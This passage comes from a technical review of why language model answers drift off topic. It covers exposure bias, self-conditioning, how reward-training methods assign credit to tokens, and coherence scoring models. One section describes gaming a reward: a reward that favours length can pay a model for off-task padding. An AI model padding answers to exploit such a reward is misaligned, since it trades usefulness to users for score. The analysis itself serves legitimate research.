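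The choice of decoding rule does not explain the disagreement. He and colleagues mainly used plain sampling and got similar results with top-k sampling, while Arora and colleagues found excess errors of 39% with plain sampling and 35% with top-k. Decoding does affect how severe the problem looks. Greedy and beam search, which only Arora and colleagues tested, had the highest excess errors and by far the most repetition. Since greedy decoding made little difference to semantic drift in the Llama 2 biographies, the high figures for GPT-2 may reflect repetition more than topic drift.

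Length accounts for part of the gap, but probably not all of it. Suppose the average extra error under plain sampling rose in a straight line to 39% at 512 tokens. The extra error on the latest token would then be twice the running average, or about 9% after 60 tokens. He and colleagues compared next-word probabilities directly and found at most 3% extra error at any length from 20 to 60 words.

The two studies also measure error differently. Arora and colleagues use the logarithm of a ratio of probabilities, which has no upper limit. If the expert gives a word a probability of 0.1 and the model gives it 0.001, the word adds 0.46 to the error. If the model gives it 0.00001, that rises to 0.92. Under total variation distance, one of the measures in the earlier study, the word adds nearly the same amount in both cases, 0.0495 and 0.05. A model that occasionally makes severe errors when continuing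 its own text would therefore look much worse on the logarithmic measure.

The choice of stand-in for true text may matter most. Arora and colleagues compared ordinary GPT-2 with a stand-in version trained further on Wikipedia. After a long real passage, the ordinary model keeps writing like Wikipedia, but after its own text it may return to its usual style, which would look like growing error. The stand-in is also a poor guide to what a person would write after garbled text, because it was trained on ungarbled text.

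He and colleagues compared probabilities directly, using a larger model as the expert and training a much weaker one on its output. The weaker model predicted badly even after real text, so any extra error was a small percentage increase. The choice of stand-in may therefore have raised one study's result and lowered the other's, but neither study varied these factors one at a time.

### Later measurements

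Cao, Valiant and Liang (2025), in *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models*, measured entropy, the model's uncertainty about the next token. For a perfect model, average entropy on its own text would equal average prediction loss on human text. They tested pretrained models of up to 72 billion parameters on texts of up to 1,024 tokens. From the beginning to the end of the texts, the loss on human text stayed flat or fell slightly, but the entropy of generated text rose. *Calibration, Entropy Rates, and Memory in Language Models* (2019) had reported a similar rise in GPT-2.

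Size barely helped on encyclopedia articles and stories, though it helped moderately on code. Cao and colleagues suggest that the model occasionally samples a token that was rare in its training data, and that this token throws the following text off topic. Larger training sets always introduce new rare tokens, so the problem diminishes slowly.

This is good evidence that errors accumulate in pretrained models under plain sampling. It is weaker evidence about assistants, because instruction tuning and lower temperatures both reduced the entropy, and the largest tuned models had too little. High entropy is also associated with incoherent text, but the drifting answer about water tariffs reads smoothly from one sentence to the next.

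A stand-in is less of a problem when a small model learns to imitate a large one, because the large model is then the real target. *Beyond Next-Token Alignment* (2026) reports that, in this setting, the gap between the small model's accumulated error on its own text and on real text grows with length. This shows that the model does worse on its own text, but not that the extra error per token increases, since the accumulated gap would grow even if that extra error were constant. *DistillLens* (2026) avoids this ambiguity by expressing the excess as a percentage of the error expected without exposure bias, as Arora and colleagues do.

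The clearest measurement of error growth along a sequence comes from finance. In *Adversarial Post-Training of Foundation Models for High-Frequency Trading*, Bismuth, Mohl and colleagues (2026) used a small model that generates stock-market messages, such as orders and cancellations, token by token. The model continued each of 4,096 stretches of real trading in Google's shares for 500 messages. At every position, they compared the spread of the generated values with the spread in the true continuations.

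The KL divergence between the two was 3.1 times as large in the last 25 messages as in the first 25. The divergence between real data and other real data stayed flat, so the method did not cause the growth.

Further training against a second network, which learned to tell generated sequences from real ones, cut the growth to 2.3 times. Extra next-token training with the same amount of computing power left the growth about the same, and picking the best of several random changes to the model made it worse. These controls suggest that scoring whole sequences reduced the growth in a way that more imitation of real data did not.

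With a different training algorithm, GRPO, the divergence grew even more slowly, but it started 75% higher and ended about where the original model's did, so a flatter curve isn't necessarily better. The experiment also doesn't show that particular early errors caused later ones. Testing that would require changing the early errors and checking whether the later ones change.

### Self-conditioning

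Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) did this with arithmetic in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*. They gave models a dictionary that assigned five-letter words numbers between −99 and 99. At every turn, the model received a word and had to add its number to a running total. The task requires no planning or outside knowledge, and all but the smallest models were almost always right on the first turn. Yet even the best model in this test, Qwen3-32B, had made a mistake in more than half of its runs within 15 turns.

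Accuracy on individual turns also fell as the task went on, which contradicts the constant error rate that $p^t$ is based on. The experimenters marked a turn correct if the model updated its previous total correctly, even if that total was wrong, so the fall did not come just from counting the same mistake repeatedly.

The decline could have come from the growing length of the context or from the mistakes in it. To separate the two, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier answers with artificial ones that contained a chosen share of errors, then measured accuracy at turn 100. Accuracy was lower than at the start even when the history had no errors, so length did some harm. Accuracy fell further as they added more errors, an effect they call self-conditioning.

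Larger models stayed accurate better as the history grew longer. Some with more than 200 billion parameters were nearly perfect at turn 100 when the history contained no errors, but planted errors still lowered their accuracy. This is probably because the models learned to produce probable continuations, and a history full of mistakes makes another mistake more probable.

Self-conditioning disappeared in the reasoning versions of Qwen3, which were trained with reinforcement learning. Their accuracy at turn 100 stayed stable even when every earlier answer was wrong. Sinha and colleagues offer two explanations. Reinforcement learning may steer a model towards the right result and away from the most likely continuation. Alternatively, the models may have avoided self-conditioning because they worked out each turn afresh, with their earlier reasoning removed from the context and no references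 back to their earlier answers.

If reward training itself fixes the problem, long essays should benefit too. If the improvement comes from reasoning afresh at every turn, essays may benefit much less, because a model that does all its reasoning before the first sentence doesn't reason again before sentence 8.

The evidence from more realistic tasks is weaker. Sinha and colleagues read annotated failures of agents, which are models that act through software tools, and judged that 20% to 48% of failures on three benchmarks resembled self-conditioning. But an agent may also repeat a mistake because the task is hard in the same way each time.

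### Errors that persist

An early error can also do lasting damage without making new errors more frequent. In *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*, Serval (2026) had Qwen3-8B process a ledger of 400 records with reasoning turned off. For each record, the model had to write the next number in a count, copy a code and add two integers, or else report that the record was a duplicate.

The model's count was right in all 8,000 steps of the main experiment, and its errors in codes and sums stayed roughly level. Errors in identifying duplicates rose about sixfold after step 200. As with the biographies, part of the rise came from what the later steps required, because duplicates of records from 150 or 300 steps earlier could only occur late. The model did not miss duplicates of recent records more often, and the rest of the rise came from new records that it wrongly reported as duplicates.

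Serval then changed one number in the model's past output, raising the count by 10. In all 20 runs, the model was still counting from the wrong number 16 to 20 steps later, but the error hadn't grown. When a reminder of the true count preceded each later message, all 20 runs returned to the right number within two steps.

An agent's error may also remain outside the text. In *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error*, Pakhomov, Pang and colleagues (2026) froze agents at 319 points where the agent had entered a wrong value in a plan, such as a weekly meal schedule. The researchers then edited the agent's history and let another model continue.

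After a note that identified the mistake and gave the correct value, the model got 66% of the next few entries right, compared with 51% after a neutral note of the same length. In another version, rewriting the history so that the agent seemed to have entered the correct value, while leaving the wrong one in the plan, lowered the share of correct entries from 50% to 44%.

A second experiment varied whether a change to a database had taken effect. When the change had not taken effect, a message reporting success cut the task completion rate to 28%, compared with 45% after a message reporting failure. When the change had taken effect, the success message raised the rate from 38% to 49%.

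A mistake in the context can therefore be helpful if its correction is also there, and hiding the mistake can leave the real damage unrepaired. This is mostly not a problem in an essay, because the text in the context is also the finished product. For example, deleting sentences 8 to 12 of the tariff answer removes both the error and the record of it.

### From wrong sums to a change of subject

A change of subject is not an error in the way that a wrong running total is, because the total has only one right value at every turn. A person could easily have followed sentence 7 of the tariff answer with sentence 8, on why reservoirs run low, so a measure that compares the model with human writers might record no error there. A model that imitated people perfectly would still digress as often as they do. Drift can therefore occur without exposure bias, and removing that bias would not necessarily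 remove drift.

The finding on self-recovery is equally hard to apply to topic drift. The shuffled passages that He and colleagues used kept all their original words, which still indicated the subject, so the model only had to recover its grammar. After a scrambled passage about Frank Headlam, an Australian air force officer, it wrote a sensible sentence about a wing commander who replaced Headlam. After random words, it wrote about a party official who died of "mild cancer of the left foot", but those words had set no topic for it to return to.

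Their measures would also have missed much topic drift. The automatic scores compared the new words with general Wikipedia text, so a fluent sentence about the wrong subject could score well. The human raters judged how well the new text fit everything before it. If the model's passage had already drifted to climate diplomacy, another sentence about the Paris Agreement would have fit much of it.

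Self-conditioning may carry over to topic drift, because a text that has digressed twice is probably more likely to digress again. But the statements about droughts are true, and the arithmetic doesn't show that true statements would have the same effect as mistakes. In the drifting answer, each sentence from 9 to 12 follows properly from the one before. This looks more like the altered count, where the model kept adding one to the wrong number.

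To distinguish these possibilities, researchers could give a model the first seven sentences about tariffs and five more, varying the number of those five that are off topic, and have it continue. If off-topic sentences make further digression more likely, the continuation should become less relevant as their number rises, even when the last of the five returns to tariffs. If the model instead tends to stay on the latest subject, the number should hardly matter, and one closing sentence about tariffs should be enough to bring the answer back.

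## How reward training treats the late part of an answer

Pretrained models can drift without reward training, and reward training could worsen the drift, reduce it or leave it unchanged. The effect depends largely on how a single score for a whole answer is converted into changes at individual tokens. The main training methods do this differently and undertrain different parts of an answer. Most of the evidence comes from mathematics, where an automatic check scores only the final result. This evidence therefore shows which parts of an answer receive the training signal more clearly than it shows how the signal would affect an essay.

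### One score for every token

GRPO (group relative policy optimization), which DeepSeek introduced in 2024, has the policy write several answers to the same prompt and compares their rewards. The advantage of answer $i$ is the distance of its reward $R_i$ from the group's mean, in standard deviations:

$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \mathrm{mean}(R)}{\mathrm{std}(R)}$$

Every token in the answer gets this same advantage. Training makes the tokens more probable if the advantage is positive and less probable if it is negative.

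Suppose four answers to the question about water tariffs receive rewards of 0.9, 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3, and the answer that received 0.7 ends on climate diplomacy. The mean is 0.6 and the standard deviation is 0.22, so the drifting answer has an advantage of 0.45. Training on this group makes sentence 12 of that answer more probable, along with sentence 1.

This mistake can average out over many groups. If answers that stop after sentence 7 usually earn more reward than those that continue to droughts, training will, on average, make the drought sentences less likely. A shared outcome reward is therefore a noisy signal of drift, but not necessarily a misleading one. If the reward model fails to score drifting answers lower, however, the signal is misleading and more sampling won't help.

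GRPO also averages over the tokens of each answer before it averages over the answers. Ignoring the clipping that limits each update, a token in an answer of $L_i$ tokens has a weight proportional to $A_i / L_i$, where $A_i$ is the answer's advantage. If two answers have the same advantage, a token in a 2,000-token answer counts one twentieth as much as a token in a 100-token answer.

*Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) explains how dividing an answer's loss by its length can lengthen bad answers. Shorter answers get stronger reinforcement per token when the advantage is positive, which favours brevity, but longer answers get a weaker penalty per token when it is negative, which favours length. If filler extends a bad answer from 100 tokens to 200 and its advantage stays the same, the penalty on each token halves.

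Their correction, Dr. GRPO, divides by a constant instead of the answer's length and drops the division by the standard deviation. They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on mathematics problems with each method. Under GRPO, answers kept getting longer even as the reward improved more slowly. Dr. GRPO limited this growth and made the wrong answers on test problems substantially shorter. They also found the division by length in five open-source implementations of PPO, an older method whose formula doesn't include it. *What Broke & Why*, a practical guide from November 2026, still recommends Dr. GRPO to developers whose models write longer answers without becoming more accurate.

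*DAPO* (2025), which trained the larger Qwen2.5-32B, reports that excessively long samples often included gibberish and repeated words, and that averaging the loss within each answer failed to penalise these effectively. DAPO's token-level loss instead divides by the total number of tokens in the group. In a group with one answer of 100 tokens and another of 2,000, every token has a weight of 1/2,100, multiplied by its answer's advantage.

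Adding this loss raised accuracy on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, only from 41% to 42%. According to the paper, its greater benefit was steadier training and healthier growth in length. Gibberish and repetition are also easier to penalise than a true sentence about the Paris Agreement. A token-level loss gives long answers more influence whether they score above or below the group's average, so it discourages drift only if drifting answers score below that average.

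Researchers disagree about the size of the length bias. In *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization*, Liu, Yin and colleagues (2026) argue that it matters little in GRPO, because good and bad answers contribute about equally to each update and their opposite effects on length roughly cancel. They find it more serious in GSPO, a variant that clips whole answers instead of single tokens. In practice this clipping discards more of the bad answers, so the preference for short good answers dominates.

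Under otherwise identical settings, their model's answers grew longer with GRPO and shorter with GSPO. The choice of training problems also changed the trend under GSPO. Developers therefore can't assume that the division by length is responsible when answers grow longer, although the Dr. GRPO comparison shows that it can contribute.

All of these weightings treat the tokens within one answer alike. GRPO's division by answer length weakens the signal for every token in a long answer, including those in the first sentence. This matters for topic drift because drift happens mostly in long answers.

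### How far back the final reward reaches

PPO (proximal policy optimization) can give each token its own advantage. It uses a critic, a second model that predicts the final reward from the text so far. Let $V(s_t)$ be the prediction before token $t$, and let $r_t$ be the reward at that token, which is normally zero until the end. After each token, the training program computes how much the prediction changed:

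$$\delta_t = r_t + V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t)$$

A token's advantage combines its own $\delta$ with the later ones, and shrinks each by a factor of $\lambda$ for every step of distance:

$$A_t = \delta_t + \lambda\,\delta_{t+1} + \lambda^2\,\delta_{t+2} + \cdots$$

When $\lambda$ is below 1, the final reward reaches a token $n$ steps earlier with weight $\lambda^n$. At the common setting of 0.95, the weight drops below 0.5 at 14 steps and is about 0.006 at 100 steps and 0.00004 at 200. Tokens near the end of a long answer therefore get the reward almost directly, while those near the beginning depend on the critic's estimates.

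An accurate critic would make this loss harmless. Its prediction would drop when the tariff answer turned to droughts, and that drop would penalise sentence 8 even if the distant reward had no effect there. But the critic has to learn to make such predictions, often from targets in which the distant reward is reduced in the same way.

*What's Behind PPO's Collapse in Long-CoT?* (Yuan, Yue and colleagues, 2025) describes a second problem, which occurs at the start of training. Developers often begin with a copy of the reward model as the critic. The reward model has learned to score only finished answers, so it tends to score unfinished ones lower. The critic's predictions then rise as the answer nears completion, and training wrongly credits the model's token choices for the rise. These errors add up over the rest of the answer, so the earliest tokens get the most undeserved credit. In the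 paper's experiments, answers quickly became shorter and less accurate.

Two changes to PPO together raised its score on AIME problems from 5.6 to 49.0. The first was to train the critic on answers from a fixed policy before PPO began. The second was to use separate values of $\lambda$, 1 for the critic and 0.95 for the policy, so that the critic learned from the undiminished final reward at every position. The policy's direct signal still faded with distance, but the policy now trained with a better critic.

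*VAPO* (2025) also adapts the policy's $\lambda$ to an answer's length $L$:

$$\lambda = 1 - \frac{1}{\alpha L}$$

where $\alpha$ is a constant that the developer chooses. As Qi, Zhou and Lee (2026), in *Best Practice Critic Optimization*, point out, the reward then reaches the first token with a weight of about $e^{-1/\alpha}$, whatever the length. With $\alpha = 0.4$, $\lambda$ is 0.9875 for an answer of 200 tokens and 0.99875 for one of 2,000, and the first token's weight is about 0.08 in both.

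Qi and colleagues compared the options using a small model and 1,460 mathematics problems. A fixed $\lambda$ of 0.99 fitted the training problems fastest, but accuracy on unseen competition problems fell after an early peak. Setting $\lambda$ to 1 avoided that fall but slowed learning. The adaptive version gave the best compromise.

### A critic that recognises only the ending

With $\lambda = 1$, the advantage simplifies to $R - V(s_t)$, the final reward minus the critic's current prediction. The reward no longer fades with distance, but the advantage can still differ between positions because the critic's prediction can change.

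In *SPPO*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) plotted a critic's predictions over the course of right and wrong answers to mathematics problems. The predictions for the two groups diverged only near the end, a pattern they call the "tail effect". Suppose a right answer earns a reward of 1, and the critic predicts 0.5 for most of it and 0.95 near the end. The advantage is then 0.5 for most tokens and only 0.05 for the last ones. This critic therefore gives the late tokens the weakest training signal, whereas with $\lambda = 0.95$ the reward had little effect on the early tokens.

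A weak training signal at the end makes sense in mathematics if the result is already settled, but an essay can still get worse after many good sentences. If the critic predicted 0.9 after sentence 7 of the tariff answer and the finished text earned 0.7, the advantage at that point would be −0.2, and training would discourage the turn to droughts. This works only if the reward falls when the answer drifts and the critic is accurate in the middle of an answer.

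The second condition often fails in mathematics. In *TPPO*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) estimated the true chance of success at several points in each answer by having the model continue from each point many times. They then checked whether the critic's prediction moved in the same direction as this estimate between points. It did so 50.34% of the time at the first check and 45.91% at the last, no better than chance. In one answer, a false claim that an equation had only one solution cut the chance of success by 99 percentage points, but the critic's prediction rose by 4.

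One critic adds up a contribution from each token, and training with it raised average mathematics scores by 7.0 and 8.4 points on two models. But in a controlled comparison, the critic got the direction right only 52.7% of the time, against 50.7% for an ordinary critic with the same loss. Better scores are therefore weak evidence that a critic can find where an answer went wrong.

SPPO gives every token in an answer the same advantage instead of trying to locate where the answer went wrong. This advantage is the reward minus the chance of success, which its critic predicts from the prompt alone. As in GRPO, an ending that drifts off topic therefore gets the same credit or blame as the rest of the answer. On a model with 1.5 billion parameters, SPPO averaged 48.1% over five mathematics benchmarks, compared with 44.1% for ordinary PPO and 47.1% for GRPO.

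### Preference training changes the beginning most

Direct preference optimization (DPO) has neither a critic nor a separate reward model. For a preferred answer $y_c$ and a rejected answer $y_r$, it minimises

$$-\log \sigma\left(\beta \sum_t \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_{c,t})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_{c,t})} - \beta \sum_t \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_{r,t})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_{r,t})}\right)$$

where each probability is conditional on the prompt and the preceding tokens. The formula gives every token the same coefficient, but the resulting changes are uneven.

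Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Earlier Tokens Contribute More*, measured the KL divergence between instruction-tuned models and their DPO versions at each token position. The divergence was largest at the early tokens and gradually declined in all three model families they tested (Llama 3, Gemma 2 and Mistral NeMo). They suggest that later tokens leave less to improve because the preceding text already makes them easy to predict. They use this pattern to justify a method that gives later tokens less weight.

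DPO can change the late part of an answer even when the measured divergence there is small. The measurement compares the two models' next-token probabilities after the same preceding text. When each model writes its own answer, an early change, such as an opening sentence that promises three recommendations, can redirect everything after it.

The result still suggests that DPO changes a model's continuations less once it is deep into an answer. If both versions had written the first seven sentences about tariffs, and the original usually went on to droughts, the DPO version might well do the same. But an average could hide a few important changes, because most tokens within a sentence are predictable, while the first words of a new sentence may determine whether the text stays on its subject.

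The methods therefore differ in what they neglect:

| Method | How the signal reaches a token | What gets the least pressure or change |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | One advantage for the answer, divided by its length | All tokens in long answers |
| DAPO and Dr. GRPO | One advantage, without division by the answer's own length | No particular position |
| PPO with a fixed $\lambda$ below 1 | The final reward fades with distance | Early tokens, unless the critic is accurate |
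| PPO with $\lambda = 1$ | The final reward minus the critic's prediction | Late tokens, once the critic recognises the result |
| DPO | Equal coefficients for all tokens | Late tokens, in measured KL divergence |

Reward training sometimes puts plenty of pressure on the end of an answer, but that pressure helps only if the reward distinguishes a useful ending from padding.

### When a preference for length pays for padding

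A reward that favours length can rise when a model adds sentences that contribute nothing to the answer, even if the reward also penalises irrelevance. Suppose a reward model scores the tariff answer by the share of its sentences that are on task, plus a bonus $c$ for every sentence. Stopping after sentence 7 scores $1 + 7c$, while writing all twelve sentences scores $7/12 + 12c$. The longer, drifting version scores higher when $c$ exceeds $1/12$, or about 0.083. If the reward model detects only half of the drop in relevance, the threshold falls to about 0.042.

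The incentive should be strongest late in an answer, when the model has run out of relevant knowledge and can no longer earn the bonus by adding another useful sentence about tariffs.

Shao and colleagues note that models trained with DPO tend to give longer answers when most of the preferred answers in the training data are longer than the rejected ones. DPO adds up log-probabilities over the tokens of an answer, so if training raises the log-probability of each token by 0.01, a preferred answer of 400 tokens gains 4 in total and one of 100 tokens gains only 1. SimPO, a related method, avoids this by averaging over the tokens.

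Recent measurements show that longer answers are often not better, but provide little evidence about relevance. In *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models*, Nohara, Nakamura and Yokota (2026) trained versions of three models with length penalties of different strengths. In many of their tests, accuracy peaked at an intermediate length. The clearest case was Qwen3-4B-Base on AIME 2024, where the best version with a penalty scored 24.7% with about 6,600 tokens per answer, compared with 19.5% and over 12,000 tokens without a penalty.

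The extra tokens had some benefit. When the experimenters sampled many answers to each problem, the most common answer was right more often in the models that wrote more, even where average accuracy had stopped rising. Individual answers had also become more scattered around the most common one. This could happen if models that reasoned longer found the right approach more often but also had more chances to make mistakes. These results don't show that the reasoning drifted off topic.

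*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) compared models' legal answers with those of human experts and found that the models tended to over-elaborate. On easy questions, the experts' answers scored 52.5 on a Spanish reading-ease scale and the models' answers scored 42.8, while on hard questions the scores were nearly equal. This is consistent with models adding material where a plain answer would do. But fuller, more technical prose can still be on task, and the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of reward training.

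Amatya and colleagues' finding on filler claims is still the closest evidence of a reward encouraging off-task text. None of these studies measures whether rewards that favour length make the ends of answers less relevant.

### Do reward-trained models drift more?

A direct test would compare the same model on the same prompts before and after reward training. Spataru and colleagues came fairly close by scoring both Llama-2-70B and its chat version, which Meta trained further with human feedback. The two models had nearly the same semantic drift score.

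However, the base model was prompted to continue a Wikipedia article, whereas Spataru and colleagues asked the chat version to "Tell me a bio of" each person. The chat version wrote more facts per biography (about 51, compared with 44), and a slightly smaller share of them were supported (42%, compared with 45%). The different prompts could account for some of this. The near-tie doesn't support the idea that reward training increases drift, but the score varies so little between models that a modest effect in either direction is still possible.

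Some comparisons favour reward training. *Topic-Guided Reinforcement Learning with LLMs for Enhancing Multi-Document Summarization* (2025) counted very long, repetitive summaries. The starting model, without topic cues, produced them at most 1.4% of the time. The rate rose to over 3% after ordinary fine-tuning on examples, but was under 0.2% after reinforcement learning. One failed summary was mostly a string of citation markers that continued to the length limit, which is a much cruder fault than topic drift.

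Reinforcement-trained models also scored higher than fine-tuned ones on overall quality in two comparisons. *LongWriter-Zero* compared reinforcement learning with fine-tuning on long examples, starting from the same two models. On the benchmark Arena-Write, the fine-tuned versions scored 964 and 971, while the reinforcement-trained versions scored 1,221 and 1,447. *ACE-RL* (2025) reports that a reinforcement-trained model with 1.5 billion parameters averaged 75.68 on long-form writing, while a fine-tuned model with 7 billion averaged 62.11. Neither result measures drift, because an overall score could rise through better style or fuller coverage even if the last paragraphs became less relevant.

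Reward training might reduce drift because, in GRPO and PPO, the model learns from answers it wrote itself, including those that wander off topic. It can learn how to continue after wandering, which it rarely practises under teacher forcing on human text. The trading model in the previous section is consistent with this explanation, since training on whole generated sequences slowed the growth of its errors. But this practice helps only if the reward favours returning to the subject. If it favours length or the number of true statements, the model can become better at writing fluent digressions.

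We found no newer study that measures topic drift by position in the same model before and after reward training. The claim that optimization pressure causes late drift is therefore an inference from how the methods work and what particular rewards favour. To test it well, researchers could save copies of a model throughout training, have each copy answer the same questions, and score each sentence for relevance. They would also need to compare answers of equal length, because longer answers have more room to drift.

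*Why is AI-generated language so hard to understand?* (Clark, Martin and Mahowald, October 2026) compares training stages for another aspect of AI prose, the features that make sentences hard to read, such as rare word combinations and stacks of three or more nouns. The study compared each model's sentences with paraphrases made by translating them into Japanese and back. In the Olmo 3 family, the excess of rare word combinations grew from the pretrained model to the instruction-tuned one and again to the reasoning model.

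Clark and colleagues suspect that training on mathematics and code rewards dense language, because the reward depends on whether the result is right, not whether a person can follow the text. To test a possible mechanism, they trained a small model with GRPO and a length penalty to turn structured descriptions of events into sentences. Without a KL penalty, the model almost always used the shorter of two equivalent wordings, for example by leaving out an optional "that". The shift extended to related constructions that were not in the training data, and a KL penalty made it more gradual.

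This is the opposite of padding, and it suggests that length penalties meant to prevent padding could have this side effect. The experiment is a proof of concept on short sentences, and the stages of Olmo's training differ in more than their rewards, so neither result establishes why the largest models write as they do. The trend also doesn't seem inevitable, since Claude Opus 5.5 scored lower than its predecessor, Opus 5, in 19 of 21 comparisons of features linked to difficulty.

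## Coherence models: judging whether sentences belong together

To compare models before and after reward training, researchers need a way to score drift, and coherence models are an obvious candidate. They estimate how well the sentences of a text belong together, and developers have used them to order sentences, rate summaries and grade essays. The best ones do very well on the field's usual test, which is to tell a real text from a scrambled copy, but a drifting answer isn't scrambled, so a high score on this test may not mean that a model can detect drift.

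### Following entities from one sentence to the next

Centering theory tries to explain why one passage is easier to follow than another that contains the same information. *Centering* (Grosz, Joshi and Weinstein, 1995) compares two versions of a story about John, who goes to a music store to buy a piano. The story seems less coherent when its sentences switch between John and the store than when every sentence is mainly about John.

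In centering theory, the forward-looking centers of a sentence are the things it mentions, ranked by prominence. The subject usually ranks above the objects, and the objects above everything else. The backward-looking center is the highest-ranked of the previous sentence's forward-looking centers that the current sentence mentions again. If this center stays the same and is the most prominent thing in the new sentence, the transition is called continuing. If it stays the same but something else is more prominent, the transition is called retaining. If it changes, the transition is called shifting. The theory holds that continuing is best for coherence, followed by retaining and then shifting.

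In the tariff answer, the backward-looking center is the city in sentence 7, the reservoirs in 8, droughts in 9 and the warming climate in 10. These three shifts in a row count against the passage. But the center also changes at sentences 5 and 6, while the answer is still on task, so shifts alone can't identify drift.

The backward-looking center can come only from the sentence immediately before, so the theory covers only local coherence. Drift is a failure of global coherence, for which Grosz and colleagues refer to earlier work by Grosz and Sidner. In that work, global coherence depends on the purpose of the whole discourse and on how the purpose of each part serves it.

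Barzilay and Lapata (2008), in *Modeling Local Coherence*, turned ideas like these into a program. It builds an entity grid with a row for each sentence and a column for each entity. A cell contains S if the entity is a subject in that sentence, O if it is an object, X if it has another role and a dash if it is absent. If an entity appears twice in a sentence, the grid keeps the higher-ranked role. Here are six of the entities in sentences 6 to 10:

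| Sentence | City | Prices | Surcharge | Reservoirs | Droughts | Warming |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | S | O | – | – | – | – |
| 7 | S | – | O | S | – | – |
| 8 | – | – | – | S | X | – |
| 9 | – | – | – | – | S | – |
| 10 | – | – | – | – | – | S |

The program then counts transitions, which are runs of neighbouring cells in a column. Each column here has four transitions of length two, so the grid has 24. Twelve are two dashes in a row, which gives that pattern a probability of 0.5. Three are an S followed by a dash (0.125), and two are an S followed by another S (0.083). These probabilities form a list of numbers, $\Phi$, that describes the text. A ranker learns a weight for each number, so that the original text $x$ scores higher than a shuffled copy $x'$:

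$$w \cdot \Phi(x) > w \cdot \Phi(x')$$

The counts describe the pattern of mentions but not what the entities are. Suppose sentence 10 had instead returned to the topic by saying that the surcharge should start automatically. With the same six columns, the surcharge would have an S in the last row and the warming column would be empty. Every count would stay the same, even for transitions of length three, the longest in Barzilay and Lapata's best models for this task. Returning to the surcharge after two sentences therefore produces the same counts as introducing a new subject. One setting, which counts frequently mentioned entities separately, could distinguish the two cases, but it changed the full model's accuracy on shuffled texts by only about one percentage point.

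The grid also misses the link between sentences 9 and 10, because "the climate warms" expresses the warming with a verb rather than a noun. Such a break isn't a reliable sign of drift. Sentences 2 and 3 share no noun either, but a reader connects them by knowing that pipes and treatment plants belong to the network.

Barzilay and Lapata trained rankers on news articles about earthquakes and on reports of aviation accidents, with up to 20 shuffled copies of each text. On new texts of the same kind, the full model ranked the original above the shuffled copy 87.2% of the time for earthquakes and 90.4% for accidents. Guessing would score 50%. When they trained on one kind of text and tested on the other, accuracy fell to 67–70%.

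They acknowledged that shuffled text only partly resembles the faults of machine-written text, so they also tested the grid on summaries. They had 177 volunteers rate machine-written and human-written summaries for coherence, and added more human-written ones that they assumed to be fully coherent. The best version of the grid ranked 83.8% of 80 pairs correctly. This test is closer to real use than a shuffle test, but some pairs compared a person's summary with one from an early summarization program, and those may be easy to tell apart.

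### Training on shuffled text

The shuffle test became the most common test of coherence models, and developers began to train neural networks on it directly. By 2021, the best models scored about 93% on articles from the *Wall Street Journal*. In *Can Transformer Models Measure Coherence In Text?*, Laban, Dai and colleagues (2021) trained RoBERTa, a general-purpose language model, to label texts as original or shuffled. It reached 97.8% within ten minutes of training on one graphics processor.

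They didn't think this made it a good judge of coherence. They thought the model had probably learned to recognise "shuffled-ness", the traces that shuffling leaves. They recommended testing only models that have never trained on shuffled text. GPT-2, for example, can be tested by calculating the probability it assigns to each version and labelling the less probable one as shuffled.

In a harder version of the test, blocks of sentences are moved instead of single sentences, and the order inside each block stays the same. On *Wall Street Journal* articles, the accuracy of a medium-sized GPT-2 fell from 95.3% for single sentences to 85.3% for blocks of five. The accuracy of human readers, who judged only these articles, fell from 97.5% to 94.0%. On Reddit posts, GPT-2's accuracy fell from 89.5% to 53.8%, which is little better than guessing.

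The blocks matter for drift because they reduce the number of bad joins between neighbouring sentences, and the drifting tariff answer has none. Laban and colleagues cut their texts to at most 20 sentences, so each has at most 19 joins. Shuffling single sentences can break all 19, while shuffling blocks of five can break only three.

### How local coherence can hide drift

An older method, which Barzilay and Lapata used for comparison, makes the problem easy to calculate. Foltz, Kintsch and Landauer represented each sentence as a vector, a list of numbers that places sentences with similar words near each other. They then averaged the cosine similarity of neighbouring sentences, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for unrelated ones:

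$$\text{coherence} = \frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{i=1}^{n-1} \cos(S_i, S_{i+1})$$

A cosine of 0.95 between two sentence vectors corresponds to an angle of about 18.2 degrees. If a text has six sentences and each turns by that angle from the one before, always in the same direction, the last sentence is about 91 degrees from the first. The text's coherence score is 0.95, but the cosine between its first and last sentences is about zero. Real texts rarely turn so steadily. Still, a measure that compares only neighbouring sentences can give the same score to a text that keeps moving away from its starting point and one that moves away and comes back.

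The shuffle test doesn't measure this difference. If the drifting tariff answer were a test item, all twelve sentences in their original order would be the coherent example, and a model would be right to prefer them to a shuffled version. A model could therefore get a perfect score without being able to detect drift. Training on such pairs could even teach it to rate smoothly drifting text highly.

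Shuffling tests are partly relevant to topic drift, because a model that detects bad joins between sentences could catch an answer that jumped straight from sentence 7 to the Paris Agreement. To test for gradual drift, researchers would need pairs of unshuffled answers to the same prompt, with equally smooth joins, where one answer stays on task and the other leaves it.

### A path with two fixed ends

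Brownian-bridge models look further than the neighbouring sentence. Brownian motion is random wandering, like that of a particle in water, and a Brownian bridge is such a path with both its start and its end fixed. In *Language modeling via stochastic processes*, Wang, Durmus and colleagues (2022) used it as a model of text with a goal. Their method, Time Control, represents each sentence as a point. If a text starts at $z_0$ and ends at $z_T$, the point at step $t$ should follow a normal distribution with

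$$\text{mean} = \left(1-\frac{t}{T}\right)z_0 + \frac{t}{T}\,z_T, \qquad \text{variance} = \frac{t(T-t)}{T}$$

The mean moves in a straight line from start to end, and the variance is largest in the middle, where the text can wander most. For a text of twelve sentences, $T$ is 11. The variance is 0.91 at sentence 2, rises to 2.73 at sentences 6 and 7, and returns to zero at sentence 12.

The method learns where to put the points by training a small network on top of a frozen GPT-2. Each training step takes three sentences from one document, in order, and adjusts the network so that the middle one lies near the line between the other two and middle sentences from other documents lie further away.

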